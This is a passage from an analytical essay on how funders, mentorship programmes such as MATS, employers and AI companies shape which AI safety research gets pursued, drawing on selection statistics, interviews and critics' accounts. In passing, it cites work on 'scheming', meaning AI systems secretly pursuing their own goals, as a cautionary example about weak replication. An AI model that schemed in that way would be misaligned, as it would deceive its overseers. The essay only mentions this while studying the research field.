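The first objection is partly wrong, because many foundations and public agencies publish scoring sheets. But the point about different principles is a good one, because a fund that makes its managers apply one set of weights may lose the disagreement that lets an unusual project find a supporter. The CAIP head suggested that each grantmaker publish personal criteria instead, which would keep the disagreement and help applicants see whom to approach.

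He was less persuasive about measurement. His scoring sheets worked for housing because a funder can count apartments and check that the beds are clean, but nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. He agreed that AI governance provides very little feedback, but thought a rough estimate was better than none. On manipulation, he replied that a funder could also score the quality of meetings. That is true, but judging quality brings back some of the discretion he wanted to limit.

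Open Philanthropy published criteria for governance grants. They included the applicant's track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks and theory of how the project would help, as well as the project's cost-effectiveness and size. It said it weighed these "holistically", and the head of CAIP could find only some of them in his rejection. Open Philanthropy has also explained why it prefers developing talent and basic knowledge to advocating specific policies. Experts disagree about which risks are worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. CAIP may therefore have been rejected because of a considered strategy, but an applicant who receives only a short email can't tell whether the decision reflects strategy or the grantmaker's habit or taste.

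Funders also disagreed about CAIP. The SFF recommended $288,000 for it in 2024, including $185,000 from the Main Track. CAIP does not appear among the SFF's published recommendations for 2025.

Formal criteria could help or hurt new research agendas. The ecologist would learn why she had failed and could improve her application or take it elsewhere. But if funders awarded points for a track record in AI safety, she would get none, and if they counted papers, they would favour researchers whose work is almost finished. A funder can try to correct for this by scoring innovation as well as feasibility, as the Alignment Project does. Whether this succeeds depends on how many points the funder gives to innovation and to feasibility, and on whether its reviewers recognise an innovation from a field they don't know.

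A funder could test the critics' main claim with a small experiment in which two grantmakers independently assess the same 50 applications by their usual method, then a new set using a scoring sheet. If their usual assessments often disagreed, funding would depend heavily on who read each proposal. If the scoring sheet made them agree more, decisions would be more consistent, but the ecologist might lose the support of the one grantmaker who would have liked her idea.

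## How mentorship programmes and introductions select research directions

A newcomer to AI safety has little to show a grantmaker. Many people find their first safety project, collaborators and referee in the field through a mentorship programme. Whoever selects people for these programmes therefore influences which ideas reach grantmakers. MATS counted 527 alumni in 2026 and has explained its selection in some detail, so it makes the best case study.

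### The chain of trust

MATS delegates its decisions through what it calls a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose scholars (now called fellows), who often choose their own projects. Staff oversee every step, but they don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety.

For the Winter 2024–25 MATS programme, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total. MATS expected to have about 80 places, 36% of the number requested, so the mix of projects depended heavily on which researchers it gave those places to.

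Staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and ended up with the 12 who were available. The advisers worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. They rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of research, and recommended how many scholars each should have. The median applicant received four ratings.

MATS generally accepted any researcher whose ratings from advisers averaged 7 or more. From those between 5 and 7, it picked some who would widen the range of topics, partly to correct for advisers' biases. If one adviser gives a researcher 10 and two others give her 4 each, her average is 6 and staff can still accept her to add variety. If the other two give her 2 each, her average is 4.7 and staff will probably reject her. For neglected topics, MATS paid special attention to the ratings of advisers who specialised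 in them, so a researcher whom only the specialists rated highly could still get in.

Staff delegated the ratings because they lacked expertise in some areas, but they had discretion over the middle band, which let them decide which topics the programme had too much of. They also made an exception for one researcher who expressed interest after the mentor list should have been final, because that person was very prominent in the field. An unknown researcher would probably have had to wait for the next round.

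### The move away from interpretability

Senior staff at MATS chose the mentors for winter 2023-24 themselves, after consulting experts they trusted. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of that winter's scholar presentations featured interpretability. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's dominance and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. One worry was that, with about 60 scholars in a field of about 500 technical researchers, MATS could accidentally steer the whole field by supporting too many mentors with the same style of research.

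The next table shows the results for Winter 2024–25, with acceptance rates calculated from MATS's published numbers. "Agency" covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how such systems could learn human values.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
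| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, 29% compared with 50% for all the other tracks combined. If interpretability researchers had the same chance of acceptance as everyone else, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten. The rates are approximate because MATS counts co-mentors as one person in some of its statistics, but the gap is in the direction MATS had announced.

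MATS has not published ratings by topic, so it is unclear whether the advisers or the staff produced the gap. Six of the 12 advisers worked on some form of interpretability. They may have rated their own speciality harshly, as did the medical reviewers whom Boudreau and colleagues studied, or staff may have passed over interpretability researchers in the middle band.

The seven interpretability mentors then received an average of 2.6 scholars each, twice as many as the governance mentors. Interpretability made up 28% of applicants but 18% of accepted mentors. It made up 23% of scholars, so the allocation of scholars reversed about half of that drop. The 23% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 52%, which counted every presentation that featured interpretability, whatever the mentor's main field.

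This is a rare public example of an intermediary that announced it would change the mix of topics and then ended up with a different mix. The rejected mentors could continue their own research, and might even have had more time for it, since 95% of mentors in the Winter 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues said that an additional scholar would take time from their own projects. A rejected mentor does lose the chance to bring new people into an agenda. Interpretability could withstand that loss because it remains the largest topic among safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

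Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations and only two on cooperative AI, the area closest to the ecologist's idea about groups of AI agents. With so few advisers working on these small agendas, one adviser's low opinion could have mattered a great deal.

### The anonymous advisers

MATS first described its advisers only by type of employer and research area, without naming them. A commenter on its post objected that readers could learn almost nothing from this about whose judgement they were trusting, because someone who had "worked at a scaling lab" (a company that builds the largest AI models) might have excellent or terrible taste. The commenter wanted MATS to name the advisers so that particular people would be answerable for the results.

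MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisers without their consent, and that anonymity let them rate colleagues honestly without fear of reprisals. It compared the system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where integrity depends on the editors, and said that the editors here were the MATS team and its primary funders. The commenter answered that anonymous review is a recent invention with an unimpressive record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be public, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its evaluators.

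MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez. The other two asked to remain anonymous. The ten named advisers also advised on the Summer 2025 programme, along with five new people.

Publishing advisers' names while keeping their ratings private is a sensible compromise. Outsiders can now check whether the advisers share a background, and advisers can still rate famous colleagues candidly. But a rejected mentor cannot find out which advisers rated her or why, so publishing the names makes the group accountable more than any individual adviser. The names also show that some advisers are mentors themselves. Nanda and Lee Sharkey, for example, had both mentored in Winter 2023–24. MATS made advisers declare conflicts of interest and ignored their ratings of themselves, but a milder conflict remains because, when places are limited, an adviser who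 rates another mentor highly may get fewer scholars for their own team.

### Central review in 2026

MATS has grown quickly since then. Its largest programme so far, in Summer 2026, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS now runs three programmes a year. It selects about 4–7% of applicants, down from 15% in Winter 2023–24.

Mentors used to screen their own applicants from the start, and their acceptance rates in Winter 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33%. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 applicant who could choose from 40 mentors, interviewed with 12 and received offers from five, an unusually high number. Seven of the 12 still made no offer, so an applicant who appeals to only some mentors benefits from being able to apply to many.

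MATS now reviews applicants centrally before any mentor considers them. For the Winter 2027 programme, it asked everyone for a general application and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the Empirical track, which involves experiments on AI models, then took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste". Only people who passed could apply to particular mentors. The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and a matching procedure combined these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

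Under central review, applicants must pass one test before any mentor considers them. In an invented example, ten mentors each have an independent 10% chance of wanting the ecologist, so the chance that at least one wants her is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If she has a 30% chance of passing the central test, her overall chance falls to about 20%. The loss would be smaller if the test mostly removed people whom every mentor would have rejected. The test also saves mentors a great deal of reading.

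A standard test may also be fairer to people without connections, because connections don't improve anyone's score on a coding exercise. The ecologist could avoid the exercise by applying to the Theory track, whose applicants go straight from the first stage to choosing mentors. She would still need a mentor there who wanted to supervise work on collapsing markets.

### Who picks the project

Selecting people affects research topics most when mentors also choose the projects, and MATS lets each mentor decide whether to do so. In 2026 a team that builds cybersecurity tests for AI models told applicants that it would assign the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. An AI control mentor proposes several projects but welcomes other ideas, and an agent foundations mentor discusses possible topics with fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week. In MATS's newer biosecurity track,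 one mentor gives fellows wide latitude, provided he agrees that the project is useful and viable.

Anthropic opens the programme for one large group of mentors with a session where researchers pitch projects. In Summer 2026, dozens of people from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations took part. Fellows had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. Whoever had pitched a project became its main mentor and had the most say over its milestones. Fellows could also pitch projects, but a new fellow may find it hard to choose her own idea over a well-defined project supervised by experienced researchers.

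Mentors also influence who continues. After the first 10 to 12 weeks, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. MATS (2026) bases these decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. A fellow who drops her mentor's project to pursue her own idea will therefore still need that mentor's endorsement later. The blind reviewers provide a second opinion, but only on work she finished in time.

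Fellows have much more autonomy during the extension, which accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend at MATS. If newcomers start their own agendas at MATS, they probably do so then, after the first project has given them some standing.

### References and introductions

MATS lists "credible references" among the features of its strongest candidates. Applicants name two referees. Staff contact them only if the application advances, and the referees fill in a form instead of writing a letter. MATS's unsigned analysis of the Summer 2026 round, *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those without one. No other type of referee was associated with as large a difference, but according to the analysis, references were less informative than scores for research and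 technical skill.

A referee who knows the field can tell a mentor, for example, whether an applicant finishes what she starts when an experiment goes badly. The ecologist's referees could say the same about her work on fisheries, but a mentor who has never heard of them may not know how much weight to give their praise. This structural hole between her referees and her mentors puts her at a disadvantage whatever the quality of her idea.

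MATS advises applicants to get references by publishing their findings, and to gain experience on other programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS. This advice is practical, but it means some selection happens before anyone applies. A newcomer who first spends three months on a project someone else designed may have changed her topic by the time she has someone to write her a reference.

The programme then makes introductions of its own. In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, the median scholar made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators, according to Rocket and colleagues. Scholars said that by the end, a lack of mentorship and collaborators had become less of an obstacle to their careers, while a lack of funding had become more of one, perhaps because they had only then begun to look for grants. These are participants' own reports, and nobody asked rejected applicants how many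 people they had met in the same months.

At the start of the programme, MATS had asked the same scholars what they would have done without it. About 24% said they would probably have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done it with one. More than a third therefore expected to do safety research anyway. For them, the programme may have had less effect on whether they entered the field than on whom they worked with and what they worked on.

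Introductions can also lead to new organisations. MATS counts more than 30 initiatives founded by its alumni, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, which is now part of Resolution, though some of these founders might have met anyway. Alumni can also soon be choosing the next newcomers. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland, for example, was a MATS mentor by the winter of 2023–24.

### Three programmes with different rules

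SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship on its own research priorities. PIBBSS, which has the most distinctive intellectual aim, brings in researchers from other disciplines. Its *What can we learn from biological and social systems* describes a search for parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. These programmes differ from MATS mainly in who proposes the research.

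| Programme | Who proposes projects | Who chooses participants | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Depends on the mentor | Central review, then mentors | 120 fellows in Summer 2026 |
| SPAR | Mentors, before newcomers apply | Mentors | Over 130 projects in Spring 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic's mentors, with fellows choosing and shaping | Anthropic, through a recruiting partner | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
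| PIBBSS | Applicants and the programme, during interviews | The programme, over several interviews | About 20 fellows per cohort |

SPAR gives each mentor complete control over whom to accept, and a mentor may accept nobody. It does not rank applicants centrally, so an applicant rejected by one mentor can still be accepted by another. But a newcomer can only join a project that already exists. Senior mentors (postdocs, academics and professionals at a lab) can propose any project within SPAR's broad areas, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars must stay close to their existing research.

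This rule may keep inexperienced mentors from leading newcomers into subjects that neither understands. It also means that MATS scholars who become SPAR mentors continue with the topics they learned at MATS. If the ecologist has a university post, she might do better to apply to SPAR as a mentor than as a newcomer, since she could then propose her own project and recruit a machine-learning student to help. But SPAR usually wants mentors to have experience in AI safety or biosecurity, so it might turn her down.

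The Anthropic Fellows programme leaves the least room for an outsider's agenda. Anthropic wants experiments that fit its own priorities, and its mentors pitch the ideas. The programme is more flexible about applicants' backgrounds, since it doesn't require a PhD or published papers and has accepted people from physics and cybersecurity. According to an early-2026 description of the programme, Anthropic checks applicants' references, tests their technical skills and discusses research with them. It also looks for people interested in working there full-time.

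A company has good reasons to fund research on the questions it most wants answered, and the results can be useful to others. Over 65% of the fellows have published work from their fellowship, including a freely available tool that traces some of the steps inside a language model. But the programme would be a poor way to discover that the company's priorities are wrong.

The ecologist should apply to PIBBSS, which lists ecology among the fields it is looking for. Applicants to its winter 2026 fellowship in Cape Town did not need a project in mind, because the programme helps them develop a proposal and find a mentor during the interviews. She would still have to interest an AI safety mentor, but the programme would try to help her.

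PIBBSS is much smaller than MATS, with about 73 alumni since 2022. Its funding may also be less secure, since its large 2025 recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund came mostly from three evaluators. People like the ecologist do have a way into the field, but there could be fewer places for them if a few evaluators changed their minds.

The programmes also share some gatekeepers. Ethan Perez of Anthropic was one of the advisers who rated prospective MATS mentors, has pitched projects to MATS fellows, and appears on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its own fellowship. An applicant to two programmes may therefore get fewer than two independent opinions. Good mentors are naturally in demand, and none of this suggests that Perez used these roles improperly.

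### Whether mentors pass on topics or skills

The choice of mentors will shape the field's agendas much more if fellows keep their mentors' topics for years than if they mainly learn how to do research and then choose their own topics. Nobody has measured which of these happens in AI safety, but researchers have studied the question in other sciences.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, used data linking nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to their mentors. They compared scientists whose mentors later won a prize with scientists whose mentors had similar track records but did not win one. The training came before the prize, so the students could not have chosen their mentors for the fame it brought. Students of the future winners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National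 Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field.

They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi conclude that the best mentors pass on a hard-to-describe skill for producing and communicating important research, which students can apply to other subjects.

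The comparison can't rule out that unusually perceptive students recognised the better mentors before the prize committees did. *Quality Matters* (2010), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, provides stronger evidence on skill. It covers mathematics departments in Germany, where the Nazi government expelled many professors. The expulsions left some students with much weaker teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' own ability. These students were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or to become full professors, so the quality of their teachers had mattered.

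*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) traced 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another afterwards. Researchers were more likely to succeed in academia if their two mentors had different expertise and they combined both kinds in their own work. This is encouraging for the ecologist, who would bring ten years of training in one science to a mentor in another.

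Mentors can also pass on attitudes. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017) found that young biomedical scientists picked up their advisers' attitude to commercial science. Those whose advisers held patents became more likely to patent their own discoveries, even after allowing for how the pairs had formed. An AI safety mentor might similarly pass on a view about which risks are serious or what counts as a real result, and a fellow could keep that view after changing topic.

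These studies suggest that a mentor's topic need not determine a student's. They don't show how often students change topics, because the finding is about the most successful students, and most of the others may have kept their mentor's topic. The studies also concern years of training, while a MATS fellow may have only 10 to 12 weeks. That is long enough to complete a project someone else has planned, but perhaps too short to learn how to find a good problem.

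Jobs may also tie people to a topic more firmly than teaching does. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. They may have learned to choose their own problems, but they now have an employer with its own priorities. A newcomer at a university who outgrows her supervisor's topic can eventually become a professor and choose another, whereas someone on a company's safety team can change topics only if the company lets her.

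MATS could use its own records to learn more about how mentors influence research directions. Its matching procedure must sometimes send two similar applicants to different mentors because of a small difference in rankings. If the two were still working on very different topics three years later, each close to their own mentor's, the likely cause would be the mentors or the jobs that followed.

### When the funder is also a mentor

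MATS depends heavily on one source of money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which about $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and its main donors' foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024, Coefficient Giving provided about 65% of a total of $6.2 million. Another 24% came from the organisation that had previously handled MATS's finances, so it may have included money from earlier donors. AI companies gave computing credits worth far less, such as $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026.

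A funder in this position can influence the choice of mentors without asking for anything. Rocket and colleagues explained that the number of scholars MATS could support depended on its funding, which depended in part on how enthusiastic funders were about the programme's mentors. Staff who expected the main funder to be unimpressed by an agenda would have a reason to leave it out, and there would be no email or refusal to show why. There is no evidence that this happened. MATS says it wants a varied set of research bets, and its main funder may too.

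Grantmakers also helped to choose the mentors. Alex Lawsen, one of the advisers MATS named for Winter 2024–25, worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy also helped fund that programme, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a $3.4 million grant for that programme and the previous one.

Coefficient Giving's staff are now among the mentors. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to work as junior grantmakers with the funder's technical team. The fellows investigate grants with their mentors, assess ideas for new organisations, and pitch neglected work to possible grantees. They may also write part of a future request for proposals, after reading the literature and asking many outside experts what it should include.

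This arrangement helps with the shortage of grantmakers, who take time to train. It may also bring in people who know more about current research than busy permanent staff. But the same funder then pays for the programme, supervises some of its fellows and lets them help decide what the next researchers can apply to do. One background the funder looks for in these fellows is participation in an earlier AI safety mentorship programme, which favours people the field's mentors have already selected.

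## What researchers, grantmakers and critics report

Since 2023, several researchers have asked people in the field why they chose one project over another and what they would have done if they had been free to choose, and grantmakers, critics and a former employee of an AI company have given their own accounts. Grant lists and selection rules don't show these things. Most of these people already had a job in AI safety or money to give away, so they could say little about ideas that never got started.

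### How ideas spread through careers advice, forums and prizes

The most systematic study by outsiders is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska and three colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: building a community through careers advice and web forums, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers and running prize competitions.

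They argue that these activities reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI) and finds forums that debate the subject. She later works on language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. By the end of the story she has learned which problems count as serious, although nobody has refused her anything. People like her then carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

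Interviewed on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalled that her team first looked at whom the FTX Future Fund was paying. The people drawn to the field came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work quickly, because they thought the work was urgent.

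Her team also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers site that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect. Favouring neglected problems should spread people out, much as the pursuit of credit does in Kitcher's model. But if thousands of readers use the same ranking and job board, they may all choose the same neglected problem. From inside the field, *AI safety undervalues founders* also criticises the site for featuring researchers and academics far more than people who start organisations.

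In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some Future Fund grants released computer science professors from a semester's teaching. She said the professors thought of this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. One could also see the grants as a funder reaching outside its own circle. The effect on the professors' research depends on what they would otherwise have studied, which Ahmed did not say.

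Ahmed, a critic of the field, thinks that fear of speculative risks takes attention from present harms. Her paper appeared in a special issue whose editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Her study of a community that mostly reads its own members' work was therefore reviewed by sympathetic peers. Anyone can still check its description of the forums and prizes, but it doesn't measure how many people changed topic because of them. Other young fields also have favourite books and places to argue, and without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety's narrow the field more than usual.

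### What employers say they need

MATS has interviewed employers and funders twice about the people they want. In the winter and spring of 2024 it held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly, usually within an established agenda. "Connectors" develop new theories and agendas. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects and communicate the results.

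Most organisations wanted Iterators, and few showed much interest in Connectors. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's idea and needed people to carry it out. One interviewee, asked about hiring another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have good ones. According to one of the report's writers, many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

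The funders' answers are the most relevant to new agendas. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few promising directions, such as the topics in Open Philanthropy's public calls and the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. The ecologist would have been offering them another speculative new agenda. This is better evidence of steering than any pattern in the grant records because the funders stated the preference themselves, although it is reported only in MATS's paraphrase.

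MATS found low demand for Connectors partly because of whom it asked. A commenter compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a new agenda may need to found an organisation, and the report deliberately said little about founders. Academics, who work on many kinds of AI system, rated Connectors more highly than companies and small organisations did.

Based on these answers, MATS decided to weight its intake towards Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It would treat Connectors more like artists in residence, with time to develop ideas in conversation. This was sensible for a programme that wants its graduates employed, but it also means existing organisations' preferences influenced who got trained. Some of those trainees will be the next people MATS interviews about hiring.

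MATS Research repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. This time, senior people who could supervise others were scarce. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

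Ordinary academic references carried little weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow at the end of a programme, covering qualities such as independence and research taste. This would help fellows find work, but it would also make a known mentor's opinion count for even more, and put the ecologist at a greater disadvantage if she had never had such a mentor.

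Employers trust references, but MATS found that test scores were more informative than references when it analyzed its Summer 2026 applicants. The two may be compatible, because employers want to know how someone works over months, which a test can't measure. But some employers also said that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If so, many of the references they rely on are based on too little observation.

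Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Coefficient Giving's search for founders in 2026 fits that prediction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it supplies the mentors, extended observation and references that employers said they lacked.

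### The complaint about a closed circle

Critics see the reliance on trusted colleagues as part of a larger problem. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, gives the fullest version of this criticism. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. The complaint is more credible because the writer had little to gain by criticising the funder's circle, though a writer without that tie might have gone further.

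The article argues that AI safety researchers avoided the slowness of universities by building their own system for training, funding and publishing, but lost outside scrutiny. Funders and researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many are friends, housemates or partners. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

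Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such ties in good faith. The worry is that people who hear the same opinions at work, at home and online will mistake agreement for evidence. Zollman's model partly supports this: fully connected groups can abandon a good option together, but only when learning is very hard. Transformer puts Coefficient Giving's spending at more than $205 million since January 2024. That is less than half of what Coefficient Giving reports for 2024 and 2025, so the figure probably understates how much the circle depends on one funder.

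Some people inside the field also think it is too insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, some of whom named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the movement's mistakes, though there was no consensus and the interviewer warned that the sample was not representative. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a forum post about the same interviews, noticed that half of the complaints came from people who wanted the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and the other half from people who wanted it to be more independent, further from the AI companies and more concerned with policy. The commenter guessed that each group had the other in mind. If that is right, people who agree that the field is too narrow can still disagree about which ideas to let in.

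The CAIP head whose group ran out of money also criticized grantmakers' backgrounds. He checked the public profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders and found nobody who had previously awarded grants outside the effective altruism movement. A few had worked for ordinary charities in other roles. This pattern could explain shared habits of judgement, but it doesn't show that people with conventional experience would have chosen more varied research.

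### Who made interpretability popular?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He attributed the interest in this field, which tries to reverse-engineer how models work, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

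The records support Hendrycks's claim about Anthropic better than his claim about grantmakers. Most identifiable grants came after the companies' early work, and MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds, set out to make the topic less dominant. Hendrycks may still be right about informal influence, because a grantmaker known to be enthusiastic about a topic can attract students to it before making any grants.

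The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered a less sinister explanation in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." On this account, demand from students, money from funders and ordinary sociability all encouraged the research, and no single person had to decide that it should happen. Companies can also discourage such work. Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some interpretability research in the week Transformer's article appeared.

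A topic can also stay popular because too few people check its results. Transformer quotes a paper warning that work on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape language research 50 years ago. Its authors took the risk seriously, but noted that a small, overlapping group of like-minded researchers had written most of the alarming papers.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, coded by one person, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations.

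### Publication review at AI companies

Companies can influence research without telling anyone what to study. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously because he feared retaliation, said an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's papers and blog posts. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was right. He also said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

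Researchers adjusted in advance. If they expected trouble getting a paper cleared, he said, they wondered why they should spend time on the project at all. His first-hand account illustrates the rule of anticipated reactions, by which the reviewers might have a large effect even if they reject very few papers.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, remembered more freedom. He felt "relatively well-insulated" from commercial work, but suspected that this had since become harder. The two accounts may describe different years or teams, since Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publication rules around 2022.

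OpenAI allows some safety papers to be published, but publication counts can't show how much research the review prevents, because a project that its researchers decided not to attempt would leave no record. One anonymous witness can establish that the deterrent exists, but not how common it is or whether other companies' reviews work the same way.

### The case for working with people you know

People have practical reasons for relying on personal contacts. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that someone he already knew was "just so much easier" to assess than a stranger from the internet. If vetting a stranger takes two hours, vetting a hundred takes five working weeks, which a small team can hardly spare. The employers MATS interviewed had the same problem, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't replace.

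Speed matters for publishing as well. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning has also deteriorated so much that some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Forum discussions can be faster and more careful than peer review.

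These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't require a closed readership. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding mainstream venues. Two had little to do with time: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. The third was that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

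A better defence is that, early on, the choice was often between a donor from this circle and no donor. Until quite recently, Krueger said, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what one feels towards somebody recruiting for a religion. Government agencies also had little interest in the subject. Some of the circle's grants were also small and speculative. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students that became MATS. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. The students were unproven, but they were not outsiders, since they belonged to a group concerned with existential risk.

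This defence explains why the circle formed, but it is now a less persuasive reason to keep the circle closed. Computer science departments have plenty of students who want to work on safety, and applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years.

### What grantmakers say about their own influence

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has conceded part of the critics' case. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, its main funding partner, supplied a large share of the field's philanthropic money, and that other donors could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". For example, it said it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had meanwhile funded some of that work.

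It also said that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures declined some opportunities that the staff thought outstanding, and partly because many grantees, especially in policy, needed money from someone else to look independent. The estimate comes from an appeal to donors, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. Still, by the funder's account, some of the best projects it knew of needed money from elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their quality. Money from outside donors would be only partly independent of the funder, because its own staff were already advising more than 20 large donors on what to fund.

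Grantmakers disagree about whether good ideas are going unfunded. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a staff shortage had held back grantmaking. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" projects there were. A grantmaker who left the governance team in 2026 recalled that proposals that were plausibly good enough were regularly rejected or delayed for a long time because nobody had time to assess them.

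They worked on different subjects, and perhaps in different years, so both could be right. Favaloro's search would also have missed many new agendas. A project is ready to fund when it has a plan, a team and a budget, but the ecologist has only a suspicion about fisheries, so she would need a grantmaker's help before she had anything to submit.

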